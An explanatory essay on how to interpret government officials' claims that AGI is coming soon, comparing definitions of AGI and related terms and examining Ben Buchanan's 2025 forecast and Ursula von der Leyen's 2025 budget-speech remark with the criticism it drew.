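# What government officials mean when they say AGI is coming soon

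## The words officials use and the parts of a timeline claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. Computer scientists have argued about it for decades. Since 2024, government officials have begun telling the public that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive soon.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress, which it advises, to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, said on a podcast that he expected something like a machine able to do almost any mental task within about four years. Two months later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, which had earlier been expected around 2050.

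These three claims describe different events, though they sound alike. Suppose a company released a model that reasoned through hard mathematics as well as a professor but lost track of any office project longer than a week. Von der Leyen could fairly say that her forecast had come true, but Buchanan could not say that of his, at least not yet. The commission's main concern would be whether the company was American or Chinese.

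In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an "illusion of consensus" in which people assume they share a goal because they share a term. They are criticizing AI researchers, but the criticism probably applies more strongly to politicians, because researchers at least debate definitions as part of their work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think much of the disagreement is legitimate, because people who define AGI differently often value different things.

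### Who counts as an official

"Official" here covers current and former office-holders, legislators, statutory bodies such as the US–China commission, and government documents. It excludes company executives and think tanks, even when officials borrow their words.

How much to read into an official's wording depends on where it appears. A definition in a law determines who must do what, and a court may have to apply it, so drafters have a reason to be exact. A bill can be drafted just as carefully but has no force until it passes. A commission's report commits only the commission. Several people usually work on a speech, and it usually argues for something. Von der Leyen, for example, was making a case about a budget.

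An official's statements on a podcast aren't binding, but they can be the best evidence of what the official means, because the interviewer can ask and the official has time to explain. Former officials can speak even more freely, but they no longer speak for a government, and what they learned inside it goes out of date quickly in this field.

### The terms

One early definition of AGI comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build goods, including weapons and more machines, from molecules. Gubrud feared that this would set off an arms race, and he discussed AI as a second route to the same danger. He defined advanced AGI as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial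 or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious. His examples of their uses include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle.

Gubrud's worry followed directly from his definition. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war, and he thought this had limited how fast countries could arm more than any shortage of materials had. A general replacement for the brain would remove that limit. So a defence body that discusses AGI as a military matter is using the word in a sense nearly thirty years old.

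Later definitions mostly left out military uses and focused on the work AI can do, as OpenAI's charter does when it refers to "economically valuable work". *AGI*, a 2025 overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term for AI that can take over the great majority of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects that last months. A model that answers every exam question correctly could still be unable to complete such projects.

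"Human-level AI" is a looser term. Survey researchers tried to make it more precise by using "high-level machine intelligence", but they defined that phrase in two very different ways. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016, reposted in 2025), meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), meant unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", apart from tasks such as jury service where being human is essential. A machine that only matched the average worker in most professions would meet the 2016 definition but fall well short of the 2024 one.

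Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition he first gave in 2024: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a screen. Its owner can run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The number and speed of the copies, rather than the intelligence of each one, account for much of what is alarming about such a system, because a single Nobel-level mind would not change the balance between states.

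All of these compare a machine with people. "Transformative AI" drops the comparison. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the older terms all direct attention to systems that are human-like or very general, whereas a narrower system might also change society dramatically. The term itself comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He then gave a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

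- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology that is itself made of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

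Politicians call many things transformative, so an official who uses the word has not necessarily made a forecast. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it had a larger change in mind than people usually, and legitimately, mean when they speak of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

"Superintelligence" is the most demanding term. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are worse than one person at much else, such as holding a conversation. Under most definitions of AGI, it could exist for weeks or years before superintelligence does.

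Not everyone distinguishes superintelligence from AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats them as two names for the same thing and sets roughly the same threshold for it as Bostrom does. The article should not be read as US policy. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "superintelligence" as a replacement name for AI in general, with no capability threshold.

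### Three stages, and the case of electricity

Two people who agree on a definition of AGI can still give different years for its arrival, because they may be dating different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates three. Capability comes when a system first meets the definition, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use it in ordinary products and work. Transformation begins when the effects show up at scale, for example in productivity figures, the labour market or relations between states. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it.

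Electricity in American factories went through all three stages. Engineers built working generators and motors, factory owners began to buy them, and two to four decades later productivity rose across manufacturing. The delay was partly because many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The larger gains came when they rebuilt their factories around electricity. A politician who announced in 1890 that electric power had arrived could have been right, even if an economist in 1910 correctly found no sign of it in the productivity figures.

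AI may well move faster. Software needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment, and they warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold. That seems right, but user numbers measure only deployment, not how quickly firms will reorganise around the technology, which caused most of the delay with electricity.

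Even specialists can easily mix up the stages. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey question from Grace and colleagues, on the "full automation of labor", as requiring economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption." They suspect that some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

The stage matters to a government because it determines how much time is left. A dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it, so security agencies need to watch the first stage. Labour and education ministries can instead track the economic effects, which take longer to appear.

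### Six questions for one sentence

Any claim about when AGI will arrive has six parts, whether or not the speaker supplies them:

1. What must the system be able to do, or to cause? (the threshold)
2. Which people is it measured against? (the comparator)
3. Does the claim concern capability, deployment or transformation?
4. By what date?
5. With what probability?
6. On whose evidence?

Take an invented minister who tells a conference: "AGI will be here in three years."

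The minister's term for the threshold could refer to Gubrud's general replacement for the brain, METR's expert who finishes months-long projects, or a chatbot that recently impressed the minister. One way to find out is to ask what the minister would have to see, three years from now, to admit being wrong. Some people try to avoid the problem by choosing something easy to count. Regulators, for instance, can set a threshold by the computing power used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues regard this as useful but crude, since the same amount of computing can produce quite different abilities.

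The comparator, meaning the person or group the machine has to match, is missing. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) shows how much this leaves open in the definitions AI companies use. The machine might have to match the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human or some average of everybody, and it might have to do so on all tasks, most or some. Excel has long beaten any person at complex financial calculations, but nobody calls it AGI. In the definitions above, the comparator ranges from a typical human to a Nobel Prize winner, and it is hard to know how many years would pass between AI matching the first and matching the second.

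"Be here" is probably the vaguest part of the sentence. It could mean that a system exists in a laboratory, that civil servants can use it at work, or that unemployment has started to rise. It could even mean that a lab could build the system but hasn't yet. When Grace and colleagues asked about individual tasks, for example, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it chose to.

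A minister who says AGI is coming "in three years" may mean that three years is a best guess, an outer limit or the earliest date that seems possible. People confuse these when they repeat the claim. Amodei, for example, writes that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. Reporting that he expects it in one to two years presents his earliest date as his best guess.

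"Will" suggests near certainty, and few people who study the question are that sure. The date can also change with the probability chosen. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the dates by which researchers gave the same machine a 10% and a 50% chance of existing were twenty years apart. A minister who thinks the chance is one in five may have good reason to prepare, but still shouldn't say "will".

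The last part of a timeline claim is the evidence behind it. The minister may have seen results from a government testing institute, received a classified briefing, or talked over dinner with the head of an AI company. Executives see new models first, so their views are worth something, but they also have products to sell. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a UN advisory body's concern that the flood of information about AI makes hype hard to tell from reality, which benefits the big AI companies at the expense of policymakers. If three ministers in three countries all heard the same forecast from the same executive, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond that executive's opinion.

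The minister's seven words could be short for claims of very different strength. They might mean "I think there is an even chance that within three years some company will have built a system that can do most desk jobs as well as a typical employee. Two companies told me so." They might also mean something much stronger, such as "I am almost certain that within three years most large employers will be using systems that outperform the best experts in every field, and our own tests point that way."

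Public timeline claims can be clearer about probability and evidence, as Karnofsky's was in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He said he distrusted the expert surveys he had looked at, because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, and relied more on long conversations with a few AI researchers. He acknowledged that the three he had talked to most, including Amodei, were close friends and not a representative sample.

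The stage is the part that needs the most care. Karnofsky's rough definition concerns AI's effects, while his detailed one mostly concerns its abilities, and he notes that neither strictly implies the other. He based the forecast on the detailed definition, so anyone who checks it in 2036 should look mainly for the abilities, and should not count the forecast as wrong merely because the statistics don't show a new industrial revolution.

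## Ben Buchanan: AI that can do almost any mental task

Ben Buchanan advised President Biden on AI in the White House until January 2025. On 4 March 2025, the *New York Times* released an hour-long podcast, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", in which its columnist Ezra Klein interviewed him about the future of AI. Buchanan's own forecast was more careful than the title.

### Several versions of one forecast

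Klein began by saying that people in AI labs and in government had long expected a system that could do basically anything a human can do behind a computer, and do it better. They used to think this would take five to fifteen years, but now they were telling him two to three.

Shortly afterwards, Buchanan said he didn't love the term "artificial general intelligence", but he thought it would fit the systems that companies would build in "the next couple of years", quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He offered what he called a "canonical definition" of AGI: "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, called this definition reasonable but thought the forecast was wrong. Buchanan himself doubted that AI would quite meet the definition in the next four years or so. He expected something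 like it, a system of remarkable breadth that would outperform people in some fields.

The title and the written description that The Ezra Klein Show published with the episode add two more versions:

| Version | What the system can do | Compared with people | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "A.G.I." | Not stated | "Coming" |
| Episode description | Almost any cognitive task | Beats them | "A couple of years" |
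| Klein's spoken introduction | Basically anything done behind a computer | Better | Two to three years |
| Buchanan | Something like almost any cognitive task | Can do what they do, and exceeds them in some fields | The next couple of years, quite likely by January 2029 |

The people Klein cites and Buchanan differ most on how well the system must perform. A system that drafts contracts about as well as an ordinary lawyer can do that task, but it doesn't do it better than lawyers, as the definition used by Klein's sources requires. Buchanan's definition doesn't specify which human the system has to match. His definition also covers more tasks, because it includes cognitive work done away from a computer, such as a nurse noticing that a patient looks worse than an hour ago or a teacher working out who started a fight.

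Someone who saw only the title would miss all of this, and would also misunderstand who was speaking and how sure he was. Buchanan was one former official, from an administration that had already left office, and he said "quite likely", which is less certain than knowing. The episode description was more accurate because it used the phrase "A.G.I. – or something like A.G.I."

The forecast changed again ten days later, when the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) summarised it in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. He wrote that Buchanan believes transformative AI is likely to arrive before the end of the decade. This extends the forecast by roughly a year and replaces a term for what a system can do with one that usually refers to its effects on society.

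### Which uses need AGI

Klein and Buchanan spent about two minutes on what AGI is and about 22 on the race with China, according to the show's chapter list. In those 22 minutes they discussed military and intelligence uses of AI, many of which don't require AI that comes close to meeting Buchanan's definition of AGI.

Cyber operations are the clearest case. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software and help defenders fix them, and either job requires great skill in only one field. Some attacks have done enormous damage without any machine learning. In *Mythos and National Power*, a spring 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, Buchanan recalled NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that spread automatically from system to system and probably cost more than $10 billion.

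AI has become much better at this work. Buchanan told the same podcast's host, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, about a hacking contest for machines that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in 2016. The machines could play against one another but were nowhere near the best humans. By spring 2026 he was discussing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found flaws in code that experts had trusted for decades, including one that was 27 years old. He judged it better than some of the best human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws, or close to the very top ones. (He advises Anthropic, as the podcast disclosed.)

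Buchanan also stressed that Mythos is a general-purpose model, not one built for cyber operations. This makes it harder to separate narrow systems from general ones. A government doesn't need AGI to break into computers, but the best tool so far came from a company that was trying to make its models better at everything. So it was reasonable for Buchanan to discuss cyber operations and AGI together, as long as nobody takes a model's success at cyber operations as proof of AGI.

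Intelligence analysis is more mixed. Spy agencies collect far more satellite images and intercepted messages than their analysts can look at. A system that only recognises ships, or only transcribes and translates speech, could take over a lot of that work. Working out what a foreign government intends by moving its ships is harder, and comes closer to requiring the general ability in Buchanan's definition. Marcus also quotes Buchanan warning of "a fundamental encroachment on rights" from the unchecked use of AI. That danger doesn't depend on AGI either, since a state can do a great deal of surveillance with software that only recognises faces and voices.

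On China, Buchanan's claim was larger and vaguer. He said that profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities would be "downstream of getting to A.G.I. or transformative A.I.", and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead. This is true almost by definition of transformative AI, if that means AI with enormous effects, but it needs an argument in the case of AGI. Marcus complains that the interview contained few detailed scenarios. He asks whether a six-month lead would bring a permanent advantage, through some weapon that nobody could copy or defeat, or just a modest rise in GDP.

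Buchanan's later answer to this question relies less on AGI. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the competition has three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. A country could win the first part and still lose overall. He pointed out that Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe. He said that a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and that a country that wastes it gets "zero points". When the host said it would be foolhardy to rely entirely on superintelligence, Buchanan agreed that he would never advise a nation to do so, but said he also wouldn't advise one to ever give up its lead in AI.

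The discussion of jobs came closest to the definition. Klein suggested that Buchanan meant systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, and Buchanan said yes, or key parts of those jobs. Replacing key parts of a job requires a much less capable system than replacing all of it. Software might prepare every tax return while the accountant still finds the clients, calms them down and answers for mistakes. To replace the accountant completely, a system would need to do nearly all of these things reliably, which is roughly what "almost any cognitive task" means for one profession.

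### The trend lines

Buchanan expected listeners to suspect corporate hype, so he said he had seen very clear trend lines when he was in the White House and not working for a company. Klein also introduced him as someone with no connection to an AI lab.

The government had some information that the public lacked, though Buchanan's claim doesn't necessarily mean it had secret evidence. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make AI companies hand over the results of their safety tests. It also set up the AI Safety Institute, which some companies have allowed to examine models before release.

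But Buchanan cited public evidence when he told ChinaTalk how he had come to his views. He called a 2020 paper on scaling laws, by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic, probably the strongest technical signal. The paper showed that language models improve smoothly and predictably as developers give them more computing power. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, was further evidence that large investments would pay off. That summer, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He held the core of his view before he entered the White House.

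In one respect he was worse placed than an ordinary subscriber. For basically his whole time in the White House, he said, AI tools of this kind weren't available on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Klein thought it "slightly damning" that the administration hadn't used Claude, Anthropic's model, for its memos. (Marcus thought this was the low point of the interview, because he presumed Claude to be a security risk.)

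The trend lines are much better evidence that AI will keep improving than that it will soon do almost any mental task. The scaling paper measured how well a model predicts text. Its results give good reason to expect that a model trained with ten times the computing power will be better, but they don't show which tasks it will be able to do, or in what year it will be able to do almost all of them. Getting from the trend lines to "quite likely during Trump's presidency" takes judgement. In late 2025 Buchanan said that AI progress was, if anything, accelerating. He called AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to do some of the mathematics used in training AI, the best evidence so far of recursive self-improvement. Yet he seems to accept that the forecast is a judgement, because he still named "how good AI is going to get and when" as one of the most important questions for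 researchers and suggested it as a PhD topic.

Marcus disputed the trend itself. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He listed abilities he thought AI still lacked, such as applying an abstract rule reliably to cases unlike those in its training data and keeping track of individuals without making things up. He had published the same list in 2001. He also cited the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released shortly before the interview, and the errors models made when multiplying very long numbers.

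Marcus wrote that AI would not replace the best humans within a few years, but about a year later Mythos was doing the work of top experts in a field that takes people many years to learn. Because this was one field rather than almost all of them, it doesn't show that Buchanan was right, but it does make Marcus's "almost zero" look far too confident. Marcus's complaint about the conversation holds up better, because Klein and Buchanan mostly took the forecast for granted and hardly discussed what would follow if progress slowed.

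### Small policies for a large forecast

Late in the interview, Klein raised the objection that has probably held up best. He said people tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive in two to three years, but when he asks what to do about it, things get "a little hazy". He thought the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back, relying on voluntary measures and asking companies only to share safety data. Apart from export controls on chips, nobody seemed able to name a policy proportionate to the forecast.

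Even the one compulsory measure, sharing test results, required little work from companies. Buchanan later defended it partly on that ground. One chief executive had estimated the work at about one employee-day per year.

Buchanan replied that the situation called for "intellectual humility" and that a government should understand what it is doing and why before it acts. He thought someone could consistently "draw the lines on the graph", conclude that the technology is coming soon, and still have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, he said, a government can do things that are good in almost any future, such as imposing chip controls, which provide more time. He also said that the AI Safety Institute would help the next administration decide how to regulate.

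Marcus at first praised this reply as a gentle correction of Klein's certainty about dates. Klein then emailed him to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about policy, not timing, and Marcus conceded that Klein might well be right. The wording supports Klein's reading, since Buchanan applies the humility to the plan and treats the lines on the graph as settled. The reply is therefore little evidence of how likely Buchanan thought AGI was.

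Klein wanted policies that matched the scale of the forecast. Lee took up his objection in the title of his article, asking what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* instead argues that talk of an unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing while existing AI already affects people's lives. It cites the Buchanan interview as evidence that the US government has been the "chief enabler" of American companies in that race.

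Buchanan's defence is reasonable as a matter of policy, since officials can be confident that AGI is coming without knowing exactly what effects it will have. But it weakens the claim that the government "knew". Marcus had claimed that chip controls and huge infrastructure investments rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is near. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions", because the administration had justified them by other uses of advanced chips, such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. If he is right, the controls are not evidence that the administration expected AGI.

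The dates fit his account. The controls came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Buchanan and a few colleagues did push for the controls because they expected more computing power to keep making AI better, but that is a much weaker belief than expecting AGI by 2029.

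### What he has said since

Buchanan's vocabulary has kept changing. In late 2025, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) called for a closer partnership between the government and AI companies without using the term AGI. Buchanan wrote it with Tantum Collins, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. They wrote that AI was progressing rapidly along "an unpredictable path". Mass job loss, which had seemed fairly close in the Klein interview, appears only as a possibility. If AI automates a large share of human work, they wrote, the government may have to pay for retraining or help restructure the economy. By then Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other companies, as the article disclosed, so Klein's point about his independence no longer applied.

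In *The Bitter Struggle*, a book scheduled for publication on 10 November, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that democracies must win the contest over AI. Their publisher's description opens with the prospect that people "may soon" build AI able to do better than humans at nearly every mental task. This AI is more capable than the one Buchanan described in his March 2025 interview, which could do what people do but not necessarily do it better. The forecast is less definite, however, because "may soon" gives no date and little indication of probability. The book's subtitle is "Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World", but publishers have a say in both subtitles and blurbs, so the interview remains the better guide to what Buchanan himself expects.

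### The six questions

1. What must the system be able to do? Something like almost any cognitive task. Read strictly, this is a demanding test, and one could check it by looking for ordinary office jobs that AI still can't do from start to finish. But Buchanan doubted that AI would quite pass the strict test in time. On his looser description, a very broad system that exceeds people in some fields, the forecast has arguably come true already, since Mythos is a general-purpose model that rivals top experts in at least one field.
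2. Which people is it measured against? "A human", with no indication of whether this means a typical worker or the best one. He expected AI to exceed people in some fields, but did not say which.
3. Which stage does the claim concern? Mostly capability. Buchanan was forecasting what systems would be able to do, and his later worry that the Pentagon and the spy agencies will adopt them too slowly only makes sense if deployment comes afterwards. The remarks about jobs and national power concern deployment and transformation, and he gave no separate dates for those.
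4. By what date? Probably by 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. "The next couple of years" suggests something nearer to 2027. Klein's two to three years would run out in March 2028, so there could be ten months in which Klein's sources had been wrong and Buchanan had not.
5. With what probability? "Quite likely", which most people would take to mean more than half. He gave no number.
6. On whose evidence? His own reading of trends that he followed from inside the White House, based largely on public research by people who went on to run an AI company. He also heard from the companies directly. According to the publisher of *The Bitter Struggle*, AI chief executives gave private warnings about their own creations in the briefing rooms that the book describes. Buchanan doesn't claim to be a leading technical expert. He told ChinaTalk that his advantage was understanding AI well enough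 to explain it to people like the president, who had the rest of the world to manage as well.

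## Ursula von der Leyen: AI that approaches human reasoning

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gave her forecast in two sentences of *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), delivered on 20 May. She recalled that during the negotiations over the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Then she said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

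That year is nearly over, but the forecast is hard to check because she didn't say what would count as AI approaching human reasoning.

### Why AI was in a budget speech

The EU plans most of its spending seven years ahead. Von der Leyen complained that officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, for a world that no longer exists, and had committed 90% of the money from the start. Less than 4% was flexible. She wanted the next budget to leave much more room for things nobody can plan for, and gave AI and natural disasters such as floods and heatwaves as examples.

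The AI example supports her case for a flexible budget because the expected date had moved by more than twenty years in about five. A move from 2050 to 2035 would have supported it nearly as well. Her argument didn't depend on 2026 being right, which may be why she offered no test and no source.

The example slightly weakens its own lesson. If forecasts from 2020 were wrong by two decades, that is reason to distrust forecasts from 2025 as well, including this one. And if the Commission could foresee what AI would do in the following year, it could have planned for it.

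She mentioned AI only once more in the speech, in a list of industries that a new investment fund would support. She used the prediction to argue for less rigid budgets, and didn't discuss how machines with human-like reasoning would affect jobs, schools or security. Someone who expected AGI within nineteen months would probably have said more about it. So she probably meant something modest, or hadn't thought much about what the sentence implied.

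It is also unclear who "we" were, or where 2050 came from. The date may reflect older expert surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by some time between 2040 and 2050. But that survey asked about a machine able to do most human professions, which is much more than approaching human reasoning. If her figure came from such a survey, part of the change from 2050 to 2026 came from switching to an easier threshold.

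### "Approach" and "reasoning"

Von der Leyen's forecast is hard to test because "approach" doesn't specify how close AI will get to human reasoning. AI could keep getting closer for years without matching it. To prove her wrong, someone would have to show that AI was still far from human reasoning at the end of 2026, and she would first have to define "far."

Over the next six months, many people who repeated the claim made it stronger. The week after the speech, a columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that she had said AI would "reach" human levels of reasoning in 2026, and treated this as a claim about superintelligent AI. In November, MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) also used "reach". Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, quoted her correctly but described the remark as a statement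 about superintelligence, which means AI that surpasses people. She hadn't used that word in the speech, and had forecast only that AI would get close to human reasoning.

"Reasoning" narrows the claim further. It usually means working out what follows from what one knows. A system could do this very well and still misread a photograph or fail to learn a new job by watching a colleague. Such a system would fall short of AGI as Buchanan defined it.

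Six weeks before the speech, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a policy document about investment, forecast that the next generation of the most advanced models will bring a leap towards AGI, which it describes as "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". This description is more demanding than the sentence in the speech, because the system has to match people rather than approach them, and on varied tasks. It is still loose, because it doesn't specify which people the system has to match or how many kinds of task count as "diverse". The forecast also gives no year, and "towards" is as weak as "approach", since any improvement is a step towards AGI.

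The plan also suggests what "reasoning" meant inside the Commission. It says that models had evolved from processing text to reasoning over the previous two years, and it places AGI after that. If von der Leyen used the word the same way, AI was already reasoning in April 2025, and her remark a few weeks later would mean only that it would soon reason about as well as people. That reading fits her wording better than AGI does, although the two texts may have had different authors who never discussed the term.

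More money depended on the plan than on the speech. The plan's forecast about AGI introduces the case for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. The best existing EU centres had up to 25,000. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion to build as many as five gigafactories. It also had other reasons to build them, such as reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and large computing centres are useful without AGI. But their size makes most sense if the best models keep needing far more computing power and gaining new abilities from it.

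### What the Commission said about its sources

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask what lay behind the sentence. The fullest account of the answer comes from an Italian newspaper, in L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*. After about three months, the Commission replied that it had relied on the professional knowledge of its services, which presumably means its own staff, and on scientific literature. It cited four people:

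- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI

Most accounts, including Combs's and the letter that scientists later sent to von der Leyen, name only the three executives. L'Indipendente's version, which includes Bengio, is probably more complete, because the newspaper was attacking the Commission for repeating industry propaganda and Bengio's name doesn't help that case.

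He doesn't run a company that sells AI models or chips, so not everyone the Commission cited had a product to sell. But the other three have an obvious financial interest in high expectations, as L'Indipendente points out. Citing four eminent people also doesn't define human reasoning or measure how close AI is to it. The four may not have been forecasting the same thing. Amodei's "powerful AI", for instance, is far more capable than a system that merely approaches human reasoning.

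It is also uncertain whether anyone consulted these sources before the speech. The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. A spokesperson told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that the Commission has clear guidelines on how staff may use AI and has its own GPT tool. The link suggests that somebody used a chatbot to look for sources, possibly to support a sentence von der Leyen had delivered months earlier. It doesn't prove some critics' suggestion that ChatGPT wrote the reply.

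Peter Kyle, while he was Britain's technology secretary, heard much less confidence from the same industry. He told PoliticsHome that he had met the people who build the most advanced models, and that none of them had been able to tell him what their technology would do in three months' time. He was partly joking, to avoid a question about jobs. But if he was right, the Commission should have treated executives' claims about the following year as guesses.

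### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex counted 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, and by the following week there were more than 200. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists their fields as cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology, which means many of them study human thinking rather than build AI. Their expertise is relevant to judging a claim about human reasoning, though perhaps less so to judging how fast AI is improving.

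*AI a velká očekávání (4)*, a post by the blogger peberanek, reproduces much of the text. The signatories called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They wrote that the executives' forecasts were marketing, driven by profit and ideology rather than by "empirical evidence and formal proof". They said the president had damaged Europe's credibility and fed a speculative bubble by repeating the forecasts without independent checks. They also worried about the Commission's staff, who have to judge AI companies' claims about their products while regulating those companies. They asked for a retraction, and for the Commission to examine marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

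The complaint about sources is strong. If a drug company's chief executive predicted a cure for next year, the Commission would ask its own scientists before putting the date in a speech. It also has plenty of scientists it could ask about AI.

The letter is weaker on whether the statement was false. An executive's financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it isn't evidence against it. Demanding "formal proof" is strange, since nobody can prove a forecast about technology. By CADE's summary, the signatories held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That went too far, because two months earlier a Google DeepMind system had performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. This result was empirical data about reasoning, though it didn't show that AI would reason like a person in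 general.

According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. The spokesperson said progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, so planning should stay flexible. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios rather than guessing the future.

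This is a fair summary of the budget argument, but it doesn't address the sentence the scientists had objected to. Von der Leyen had not predicted "human-level AI", so the Commission conceded nothing by denying it. She had said that "we expect" AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". The spokesperson defended the change since 2020 but did not defend the date in that forecast.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, connect the remark to spending and argue that the Commission has built the same speculation into its policies. They quote the Action Plan's forecast about AGI and mention Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who went much further than von der Leyen when he said that machines now "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter.

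The critics' argument works better for some policies than for others. The plan for gigafactories is based partly on expected leaps in AI's abilities. But the critics also object to the Commission's in-house chatbot, which costs about €7 million over three years, and to its advice that organisations should consider AI as a possible solution in any strategic decision. Either may be a bad idea, but their merits depend on what AI can do now, not on how soon AGI arrives.

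### How the forecast looks at the end of 2026

If von der Leyen meant that AI would come close to an ordinary person at everyday reasoning in writing, she was right. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its designers chose them because people without specialist knowledge did better on them than the best models. Nine such people averaged 83.7%. The designers used to note on the website that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable, an Anthropic model that scored 81.9%. They have since crossed that claim out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's heading, presumably because a newer model has overtaken the nine people. Nine is a very small group, and different people might have scored several points higher or lower, but even Claude Fable's score is close enough to theirs to count as approaching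 it.

If she meant the hardest reasoning that people do, she was also right, but too cautious. This year AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so in mathematics they have done more than approach human reasoning.

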